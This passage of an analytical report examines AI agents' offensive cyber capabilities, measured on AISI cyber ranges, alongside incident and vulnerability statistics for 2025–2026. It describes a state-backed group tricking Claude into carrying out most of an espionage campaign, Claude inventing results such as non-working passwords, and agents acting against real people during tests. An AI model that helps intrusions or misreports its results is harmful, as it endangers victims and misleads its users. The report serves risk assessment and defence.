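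*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* applied this method to tasks ranging from commands that take under a minute to challenges that take hours. In a later study with ten professional security experts, the safety company Lyptus Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of about three hours at 50% success. It also found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

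AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the stricter 80% standard. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months, or almost tripling each year. By February 2026, its estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by so much that the test could barely measure them. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take people 8 to 12 hours, on every attempt. The doubling times are less precise than they look, because AISI timed people on only some of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

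### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Anthropic reported that the model had found unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser and written working attacks for them. Anthropic was describing its own product, so AISI's tests are a useful outside check.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved expert-level challenges 73% of the time. No model had solved any before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step exercise, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the exercise did not properly test it against the industrial equipment.

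AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference between three and six successes could easily be luck. The first success on Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to luck, since every other model had failed.

These networks had no defenders, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

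Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the index's trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities, partly because GPT-5.5 got similar scores and its release caused no catastrophe. According to Epoch, some of the comparisons that showed the two models level had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others had used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

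Most of the tests in the index measure how well a model turns a known vulnerability into a working attack. Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding vulnerabilities. Companies in Project Glasswing found many more than before, but they also had up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

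Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in building working attacks. This matters for attack rates because attackers who use published vulnerabilities, as many did in autumn 2026, need that skill most and have little use for new discoveries.

### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months working with the security company SpecterOps to build Zero Energy, a cyber range intended to stay difficult. The NCSC reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separately managed networks for the office, the administrators and the research division. The designers followed much of the standard security advice and did not deliberately add a way in. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that an agent had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems and received no instructions beyond that goal.

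AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports the results of the institute's first use of the range. Both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never did.

| Model | Range | Completed runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
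| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. News reports focused on the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). Some reports compared those five hours with the five months it took to build the test. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) argues that comparing the time to build a test with the time to pass it doesn't show how AI compares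 with human attackers.

The models' methods surprised AISI more than their speed. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. In late November the NCSC said that agents gave attackers no new capability, and on 1 December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two are compatible because the first describes the attacks the agency was seeing and the second describes what the best models can do.

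At Zero Energy, too, no person or AI agent watched for alerts or responded to them, although security software ran automatically on its machines. The test therefore provides no evidence that the models could avoid detection or keep their access once a company noticed them. Zorz lists other ways the range was easier than intended. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into outward-facing machines, so they effectively started with a foothold, though they had no passwords.

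Other differences could make a real company harder or easier to attack. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, so an agent has less to search but also fewer openings. It has no employees to fall for a fake message. AISI also kept internet access off throughout the test. It had paused its riskiest tests after agents acted against real people in the summer. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists tighter internet controls among the changes AISI made before resuming most of those tests. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" because better tools, a larger budget or a human guide might improve it.

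A perfect score on one network doesn't guarantee the same result on others. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on a different set of complete attack scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On challenges that use real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17%. Neither model solved any in the top difficulty category.

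OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating. AISI, which tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, says its results support the rating. OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and gives only vetted security users a version that refuses less.

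In May 2025, the NCSC forecast a 25–35% chance of fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027. Zero Energy doesn't make that forecast wrong, because the models started with a foothold and faced no defenders. But anyone making the same forecast in December 2026 would have good reason to give a higher probability.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented real operation is a Chinese campaign against about 30 organisations, which Anthropic described in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and was highly confident that the group behind it worked for the Chinese state. The group tricked Claude into helping it attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the attacks succeeded in a small number of cases.

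Anthropic credited Claude with 80 to 90% of the work. Claude examined the targets' systems, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. People intervened at perhaps four to six points in each operation to choose the targets, approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, and decide what to steal.

Claude also made up results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its work. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully automated attacks. On a cyber range, such errors waste some of an agent's tokens, but in a real operation a false report of success can send the attackers after something that doesn't exist, and each failed login gives the victim another chance to notice them.

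Security researchers criticised the report for including none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or malicious files, that would have let others check the account or look for the same attackers. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, expected existing defences to catch the group's tools, most of which were standard and publicly available. Others pointed out that Anthropic benefits when people think its models are powerful. The company also had to correct its claim that Claude made thousands of requests per second, because it had made thousands in total, often several per second.

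The criticism weakens the 80 to 90% figure more than the claim that the campaign took place. Anthropic didn't explain how it measured the share, and counting actions would produce a high figure for any program that sends a lot of requests. Four approvals are a tiny share of the actions in an operation, but it would have stopped without them. Amazon and the FBI have since independently described attacks in which agents do most of the work, which makes the general picture easier to believe. The FBI's December notice also lists 102 internet addresses, the kind of detail that Anthropic left out.

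### What people still did in late 2026

The FBI wrote on 5 December that attackers were using agents to "streamline multiple phases" of an intrusion, from reconnaissance to data theft, and described a shift towards "largely automated" attacks. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, writes that the tools automate every step. This is a stronger claim than the FBI's, because a "largely automated" attack could still involve people in some of the work. The notice doesn't name any victims or explain what the attackers did themselves.

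ARTEX needs little from people beyond an objective, and MONST3R-AI needs a list of targets and a spending limit. The key-stealing agents that Amazon observed found their own targets. The Chinese group of 2025 approved each major stage, but some attackers in late 2026 apparently gave their orders at the start and came back for the results.

This may reflect different aims as much as better agents. A spy agency that breaks into the wrong ministry can cause a diplomatic crisis, so it has good reason to approve each stage of an attack. A criminal who attacks hundreds of small firms loses little when an agent makes a mistake.

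Nobody has published a figure for ARTEX comparable to Anthropic's 80 to 90%. "Largely automated" could mean 60% of the work or 95%. In the earlier bottleneck calculation, with agents 20 times as fast as people, automating 60% of the work would allow 2.3 times as many crimes, and automating 95% would allow ten times as many.

### How soon attackers get the best models

The strongest models are closed, so people can use them only through their makers, who can watch for misuse and ban accounts. Open-weight models have no such controls, and their makers can never withdraw them. Defenders therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

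AISI measured this gap in July 2026. The best open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. On single challenges, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

If a gap of four to seven months holds, open-weight models should have matched the first Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and should match GPT-6.2 Astra between March and June 2027. AISI warns against extrapolating like this because its results don't show whether open-weight developers can repeat the large jumps of spring 2026. The larger gap on ranges also suggests that long operations are harder for open-weight models than single tasks. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from these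 models, so its tests probably underestimate them slightly.

A developer can try to remove dangerous skills before release. The Chinese company Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The omission doubled the model's failure rate but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, which had scored 33%. The weights have been public since 4 November, so people with the right data and enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

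Many attackers don't need the best model. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models even when it was new. But for the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could try about 70 networks with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model may therefore be the better choice for someone looking for the weakest firms, which is consistent with the popularity of DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models among ARTEX users.

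AI agents also help novices carry out attacks. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that an agent such as Claude Code can write and run attack scripts on demand, and that installing one is getting easier. Attackers with stolen keys can also make some use of closed models immediately, though usually with the safeguards on.

### From a range to a rate of attacks

AISI's ranges begin once the agent already has some access, so success on one shows that an agent can turn a small intrusion into control of the whole network. This ability does not, strictly speaking, increase the number of intrusions.

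This can still affect the number indirectly. Suppose attackers get into one out of every 20 networks they try and, working by hand, take over 30% of those they enter. They need about 67 attempts for each takeover. If agents take over every network they enter, attackers need only 20, so the average attempt yields 3.3 times as many takeovers. At the same number of attempts, the parts supplier is no more likely to have an intruder, but an intruder is much more likely to take over its whole network. Because each attempt yields more, attackers will probably make more of them.

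Active defenders would reduce that gain. Suppose a security team has a 10% chance each hour of noticing and stopping an agent. An agent that needs 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would finish about 20% of the time. One that needs GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours would finish about 1% of the time, although the two models looked equally successful without defenders.

Little published evidence comes from tests with a live defender. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0% and 55%, depending on the set-up, once an automated defender began closing off their routes. The company develops such software, so it has an interest in the result. RAND argues that tests should include active defenders. Evidence from working networks is nearly as scarce, though a Stanford study cited by RUSI found that an agent beat most human professionals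 at some kinds of authorised testing in live company networks.

An attacker on a real network can sometimes benefit from an earlier intrusion. RAND saw one model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same system. On a cyber range, each agent usually starts with a clean copy of the system. A firm that only partly repairs the damage from one intrusion may take less time and money to attack the second time.

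A range is also a single target, so scores on it can jump from zero to 100% once a model is good enough. Attack rates are unlikely to jump like that, because real networks vary widely in difficulty. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, a cheap agent could breach 700, a model like Mythos Preview another 200, and one like GPT-6.2 Astra another 80. The last improvement would raise the number of vulnerable companies by 9%, from 900 to 980. But those 80 companies would be the ones that spent heavily on security, presumably because they had the most to lose.

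## Whether attacks rose in 2025 and 2026

Agents that can breach many companies will raise the number of attacks only if criminals use them for attacks they would not otherwise have carried out. The best check is government counts that began before attackers had agents. Counts from Britain and New Zealand show no clear rise before the summer of 2026. That October, Japan received 830 breach reports in 16 days, up from fewer than 200 a month in spring. In November, Britain's NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen since September.

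### The counts before autumn 2026

Incident counts can rise sharply without agents, as British figures show. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK: NCSC Reports 130% Spike in "Nationally Significant" Cyber Incidents* (2025), the NCSC recorded 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. Agents probably had little to do with the increase, because Anthropic first noticed the Chinese campaign that relied on Claude in mid-September 2025, after that period ended.

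Pinsent Masons' *UK cyber watchdog sounds preparation warning after sharp rise in significant attacks* reports that the number of serious incidents more than doubled, even though organisations asked the NCSC for help about as often as before. The NCSC gave support in 429 cases in the year to August 2025. If it handled about as many the year before, the share it rated nationally significant rose from 21% to 48%. Some of that rise was surely real, since attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op did great damage. But NCSC staff decide which incidents to rate as nationally significant, and they may have become more willing to use that rating.

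| Count | Earlier period | Latest period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks reported to Britain's NCSC | 1,727 (year to August 2025) | 1,831 (year to August 2026) | +6% |
| Cases the NCSC supported | 429 (same year) | 337 (same year) | −21% |
| Incidents the NCSC rated nationally significant | 204 (same year) | 80 (same year) | −61% |
| Incidents recorded in New Zealand | 1,249 (July–September 2025) | 1,164 (January–March 2026) | −7% |
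| Breach reports in Japan, monthly average | 105 (year to March 2026) | 211 (April–September 2026) | +101% |

The figure of 80 is probably not comparable with the 204, and it also does not match Horne's figure of four such incidents a week. According to The Record, Horne said in April 2026 that the weekly rate had held fairly steady since October and that most of these incidents now came from hostile governments rather than criminals. The total number of reports is probably the most reliable of the three British series, and it barely rose. NCSC's *Understanding the threat* (2026) says the annual review covers the year to 31 August 2026, so none of the three series covers the autumn.

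News coverage has also introduced errors. In a lecture at RUSI, Horne said that the NCSC had managed about 200 incidents affecting critical national infrastructure. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) says this was in the 12 months to May 2026, while Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* (2026) says it was from January to May. The 12-month period is more likely to be right, because 200 incidents in five months would be a rate of 480 a year for infrastructure alone, and the NCSC supported only 337 cases of all kinds in the year to August. The Computer Weekly headline also attributes all 200 incidents to hostile states, although Horne linked only about three-quarters to them.

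New Zealand's quarterly series is steadier. Its National Cyber Security Centre recorded 1,249 incidents in *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025*, 1,131 in *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025* and 1,164 in *Quarter One Cyber Security Insights* for 2026. Most of these incidents are minor (1,101 of the 1,249), so the total could easily stay flat while serious incidents rose. The agency rated five, four and then 13 incidents in those quarters as significant or worse, but one busy group of attackers could account for all 13. Reported losses vary even more, from $12.4 million to $3.2 million and then $5.6 million, because a few dozen victims account for nearly all the money.

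Two private counts could fill some of the gaps. Researchers count ransomware victims by reading the websites on which gangs name the companies they have attacked. These lists appear quickly, but gangs tend to leave out victims who pay, and they sometimes invent others. Insurers know how many policies they have sold, so they can calculate claims per customer. But they see only insured firms' losses that are large enough to claim for, and their figures for autumn 2026 will probably not appear until 2027.

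### ARTEX from July to December

A developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX on GitHub in the summer of 2026. The FBI dates the release to July in its alert of 13 November, which Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces, whereas Greig dates it to August. According to the FBI, ARTEX collected 1,500 to 2,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, within ten weeks. The developer withdrew it on 8 October. If the ten weeks ended then, they began on 30 July, so the two release dates may be only days apart.

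Attackers were using ARTEX by August. In South Korea, criminals seeking money attacked financial institutions and took personal information on about 67,000 people. Other attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing companies' computers, and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other customer accounts. Microsoft attributed that attack to Chinese state-backed hackers, Greig writes. Greig also mentions attacks on Japanese financial institutions. Martin writes that attackers broke into the European Commission in October, reportedly using ARTEX.

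*FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike linked an October campaign against more than 200 organisations to a group it calls Vapor Panda, which used the same tool. Switzerland's cyber agency has confirmed five attacks involving AI agents.

These numbers can't be added up. The 67,000 are people whose data came from a handful of institutions, the 2,250 are accounts that attackers tried to enter, and the 200 are organisations that a campaign targeted. Only the Swiss figure is a count of attacks. It is tiny, but it includes only confirmed cases, and many victims will never learn whether an agent attacked them.

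The developer took ARTEX off GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse. The developer said that malicious actors had misused it and denied responsibility for their crimes. Copies and the commercial version, ARTEX PRO, stayed available.

Like Check Point, the security company Censys found about 1,600 ARTEX consoles (the control panels used to run it) open to the internet in early November. A later count, which ThreatRoundup takes from The Hacker News, found 8,427 in records that a web crawler gathered between 1 June and 24 November. Censys counted consoles that were open at about the same time, while the later count included every console the crawler had found, even if it had since shut down. An installation that moved to a new internet address may also have been counted twice. The difference between the two counts therefore doesn't show that ARTEX grew fivefold in three weeks.

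The crawl does show that removing ARTEX from GitHub did not stop it from spreading. The crawler had found 831 consoles by 8 October, or about 80 a week since the release. It found another 7,596 in the next seven weeks, more than 1,000 a week. News of the abuse presumably attracted new users, including security researchers as well as attackers.

The American warnings came after most of this growth. The FBI issued its ARTEX alert on 13 November. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that in early December CISA published guidance on agentic offensive frameworks and said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. On 5 December the FBI widened its warning from ARTEX to AI agents in general and added law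 enforcement to the list of targets. Neither agency has published how many incidents it recorded, so these statements can't show how much attacks rose in the United States.

### Japan's 830 reports in 16 days

Japan has published the sharpest rise. Companies there must report a breach of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes the commission's first preliminary statistics on these reports. The commission received 2,094 reports between 1 April and 16 October 2026, compared with 1,256 in the whole previous fiscal year. It received 830 of them in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for September.

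Comparing 16 days with a month requires a common rate. *Double Trouble* says only that April, May and June each had fewer than 200 reports, but the other figures narrow the range. Subtracting September and October from the total leaves 961 reports for April to August. July and August each had more than 200 and fewer than September's 303, so together they had between about 400 and 600. That leaves roughly 360 to 560 for April to June.

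| Period | Reports | Reports per day | October's rate compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 | ×15 |
| April–June 2026 | about 360–560 | 3.9–6.1 | ×8.5 to ×13 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 | ×5 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 | |

Reports were rising well before October. The commission received 1,264 from April to September, slightly more than in the whole previous year. Part of that increase came in spring, before ARTEX was released.

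One break-in can produce many reports, which is probably the main reason to distrust the October figure. When someone breaks into a service that stores customer data for hundreds of companies, each company may have to file a report. On 13 November, an attack on KARTE, a Japanese service that companies use to handle customer information, affected about 2,200 companies, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026). If each filed a report, that attack alone would have produced more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October.

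KARTE came too late to affect the October count, but smaller cases of the same kind could have inflated it. At the spring rate, 16 days would have brought 63 to 98 reports, compared with the 830 counted in October. Repeated reports of the same break-ins would have to make up about 90% of the 830 to explain the whole increase. Even if half were repeats and spring had none, the number of separate break-ins would still have risen four- to sevenfold.

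A private survey by MM Research Institute, reported in part by Tuoi Tre News, counts breach cases instead of reports. The institute found 237 cases in November, 52 of them at companies that provide cloud services such as email distribution. Such providers had fewer than ten cases a month until the summer, so breaches at them rose at least fivefold. An attacker who wanted the most data from one break-in would choose these companies.

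The survey's total is much lower than the official one, at about eight cases a day in November. That is only 1.3 to 2 times the number of official reports per day in spring. This comparison almost certainly understates the rise, because a research firm is unlikely to hear of every breach that companies report to a regulator. Even so, the gap between eight cases a day and 52 official reports a day suggests that many of the reports concerned the same break-ins.

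Publicity may also have contributed to the October jump. By 12 October, Japan's ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*). Companies that searched their systems after hearing such warnings may have found intrusions from the summer. The three-to-five-day reporting deadline starts when a company discovers a breach, so the report could come months after the intrusion. Some breaches from earlier months would then be counted in October, making the jump look steeper than it was.

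But the rise lasted more than two weeks. On 28 October, the video game publisher Bandai Namco, the retailer Don Quijote and Kyushu University were among those that said attackers might have taken personal data, Xinhua reports. All Nippon Airways and the company behind Muji said the same two days later. Companies may have become more willing to admit breaches by then, but a backlog of old cases should have begun to run out.

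It is less clear how much of this was due to AI agents. *Double Trouble* reports that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, but does not give a share or explain how investigators would know. The commission's figures also exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so the 830 should not include the attacks on Japanese financial institutions, which are among the few attacks in Japan that Greig links to ARTEX.

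The number of people affected is an even worse guide to the number of attacks. The total for breaches from April to mid-October was about 260 million, roughly twice Japan's population, because it counts a person again for each breach. Six attacks exposed the information of more than ten million people each, so together they account for more than 60 million of the total.

### Three British statements in three months

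The NCSC's statements changed quickly over the autumn. In September, Chismon predicted that AI-enabled attacks would grow. On 3 November, Martin wrote that experts had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. On 24 November, the agency said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

The last two statements concern different things, though they seem to conflict because the rise had supposedly begun two months before the NCSC announced it. The statement of 3 November was about software flaws, and an agent that finds a forgotten access key can break in without exploiting one. The NCSC says agents now take minutes to find things like forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces between programs. Investigators also need time to establish how an attacker got in, so the agency might not have taken a case from early October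 into account by 3 November.

The NCSC's 2025 forecast was fairly accurate about where attacks would increase. It expected AI to increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. In November 2026 it wrote that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

The NCSC gave no figures for the "marked rise", so it could have been almost any size. In the year to August, the NCSC received about 150 reports of attacks a month. Suppose two of the attacks reported in August involved agents, and 20 of those reported in November did. Attacks involving agents would have risen tenfold, but the total would have risen only 12% if all 18 extra attacks were new, and not at all if attackers had used agents for attacks they would have made anyway.

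The agency said organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks, and it named five frameworks besides ARTEX. Counting only ARTEX attacks would therefore understate agent activity, but counting everything that looks automated would overstate it by including ordinary scanning software.

### New attacks, or old attackers with new tools

Most of the evidence from autumn 2026 comes from agencies and companies that looked for AI in attacks and found more of it. This leaves it unclear whether the total number of attacks rose. If a gang that carries out 100 attacks a month by hand starts using ARTEX for 60 of them, AI-assisted attacks rise from zero to 60, and the FBI and the NCSC are right to warn about them, but the total is still 100.

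For state-backed groups, a change of tools is a likely explanation. China's government hackers were breaking into foreign networks long before ARTEX existed, and would no doubt have carried out attacks in October without it. They may have used the time that agents saved to attack more targets. One campaign targeted more than 200 organisations, but the group behind it might have run a large campaign anyway, and nobody has published a count of its attacks from a year earlier.

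A more useful figure comes from Rapid7, an American security company. AI appeared in 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, according to Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*. This share limits how far AI could have raised the total. Even if none of those incidents would have happened without AI, the other 92% would have, so the total was at most

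**1 / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 1.09**

times what it would have been. AI therefore added at most 9% to the incidents Rapid7 tracked. The same formula gives the ceiling for other shares:

| AI's share of incidents | Largest rise in the total that AI could have caused |
|---|---|
| 8% | ×1.09 |
| 25% | ×1.33 |
| 50% | ×2 |
| 80% | ×5 |
| 90% | ×10 |

Rapid7's investigators may have missed some cases, since an intruder's use of AI often leaves no obvious trace. If they recognised it only a quarter of the time, the true share would be 32% rather than 8%, and the ceiling would be about 1.5. But the 8% may also include incidents in which someone only used a chatbot to write a fake email, which has little to do with agents. If half of the attackers who used AI would have attacked without it, the 8% would mean an increase of only about 4%.

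The third quarter ended on 30 September, so it includes the first two months of ARTEX but not October. Rapid7's figure is good evidence against a large worldwide rise in attacks over the summer, at least among the kinds of organisations Rapid7 tracks, but it does not cover what happened afterwards. If AI had caused attacks to double in the autumn, it would have accounted for at least 50% of them, about six times its third-quarter share. That is possible, given how fast ARTEX spread in October, but it would be a remarkable change in a few weeks.

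Counts that include attacks made with any tool are better for detecting new attacks, because they don't change when a gang switches to ARTEX. The Japanese figures are the only such counts that cover any of the autumn. They strongly suggest that attackers broke into more Japanese companies than before. They don't show whether those attackers were new or had switched from attacking another country.

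### How large a rise the figures support

The figures for the period before July 2026 don't show a general rise in attacks. British reports rose 6% in a year, and New Zealand's total was flat until its latest count in March. Japan's reports had grown since the previous year, but that increase began before ARTEX and could have many causes. Over the summer, Japan's reports came in at more than double the previous year's rate. Rapid7's share is consistent with only a small effect of AI on the incidents Rapid7 tracked.

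A two- to sevenfold rise in separate breaches in Japan seems a reasonable estimate for October and November. The upper end assumes that half of the official reports were repeats, and the lower end relies on the private survey, which probably misses many cases. The KARTE attack is a good reason not to take the official reports at face value, which would give an eightfold or larger rise. Any estimate of how much of the rise is due to agents is still a guess.

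No published figure supports a claim that attacks doubled or more worldwide. If Japan normally had 5% of the world's incidents and everywhere else stayed the same, a two- to sevenfold rise there would increase the global total by only 5 to 30%. Other countries also had agent-run attacks, including South Korea, the United States and Switzerland, so the true increase may well be larger. But a worldwide doubling would require big rises in countries that have not yet published counts for the autumn.

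These are all counts of incidents, so attempts may have risen far more than the counts did. Intrusions may have risen less, because victims may now be noticing a larger share of them, since the NCSC describes the current frameworks as noisy and easy to detect.

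## Whether more discovered flaws lead to more exploitation

Incident counts depend on victims noticing a break-in. Lists of exploited vulnerabilities draw on other evidence, such as attacks on decoys, so they can be used to test the common fear that AI will uncover so many flaws that attackers will have far more to exploit. AI has helped people find more flaws in 2026. Attackers have exploited more flaws than in 2025, but by most counts exploitation has grown much more slowly than discovery.

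### From discovery to mass exploitation

BeyondTrust makes software that lets technicians control other people's computers remotely. An AI agent called Hacktron found a serious flaw in the software, which became public in February 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that one group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and that five more had followed within a week.

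Most flaws are never widely exploited. Usually the finder tells the software's maker privately, and the maker writes a patch. Once the patch and the CVE are public, owners can install the patch, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to see roughly where the flaw was. If someone then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw, and it works reliably on a few targets, many attackers may use it on every exposed machine they can find.

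Agents can help both sides at most of these steps:

| Step | Defenders | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Agents search the maker's code | Agents search for zero-days |
| Releasing a patch | Agents write and test fixes, which people approve | Agents compare the two versions to see what changed |
| Writing an exploit | Agents confirm that a reported flaw is real | Agents turn a published flaw into a working attack |
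| Using it widely | Agents help to spot attacks | Agents try the exploit on many systems at once |
| Installing the patch | Little help so far, since a bad change can stop a business working | – |

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), the study Markovic covers, suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI on published patches than to look for zero-days.

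### Counts of flaws, patches and exploitation

Zero Day Clock, a website that compiles public data on vulnerabilities, counts about 40,000 new CVEs in 2024, 49,000 in 2025 and 57,883 in the first eight months of 2026. Google's monthly figures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that experts expect 96,000 for the whole year.

These totals are an imperfect measure of discovery. More organisations can now issue CVEs, which raises the count even if nobody finds more flaws. But cloud companies often fix flaws that AI has found in their own services without requesting a CVE.

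Nobody seems to count patches worldwide. The largest single figure comes from Horne, who Martin reports said that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Very few such flaws lead to known attacks. Only nine Linux kernel flaws joined CISA's KEV list between January and late November 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

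Several organisations count exploited flaws but define them differently. Google counts those that became public and were exploited in the same period. CISA's list is short, and 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month* gives its earlier totals. VulnCheck's list is several times longer than CISA's, and its figures come from *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) and *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026). Rapid7 counts only flaws of high or critical severity. Its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* covers 2024 and 2025, and *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the figure for the third quarter of 2026.

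| Count | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 so far | Change in pace since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New CVEs | about 40,000 | about 49,000 | 57,883 (8 months) | +77% |
| Exploited flaws, Google | – | 127 | 141 (8 months) | +67% |
| Additions to CISA's KEV list | 186 | 245 | 324 (to 27 November) | +45% |
| First listings in any of several KEV lists, Zero Day Clock | 868 | 852 | 674 (8 months) | +19% |
| Exploited high-severity flaws, Rapid7 | 71 | 146 | 43 (July–September) | +18% |
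| Additions to VulnCheck's KEV list | – | 884 | 495 (6 months) | +12% |

Every count of exploitation rose, but the counts that cover the most flaws rose least. A third of the flaws VulnCheck added to its list in early 2026 were in software for running websites, many of them in small WordPress add-ons. Google's count covers far fewer flaws and grew almost as fast as disclosures did. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates "High Risk" grew fastest, from 28 in 2025 to 75 in eight months of 2026, or four times as many per month. Google's own analysts assign these ratings, so a change in how they apply them could explain part of the increase. Still, attackers appear to have increased their use of serious flaws much more than their use of flaws in general.

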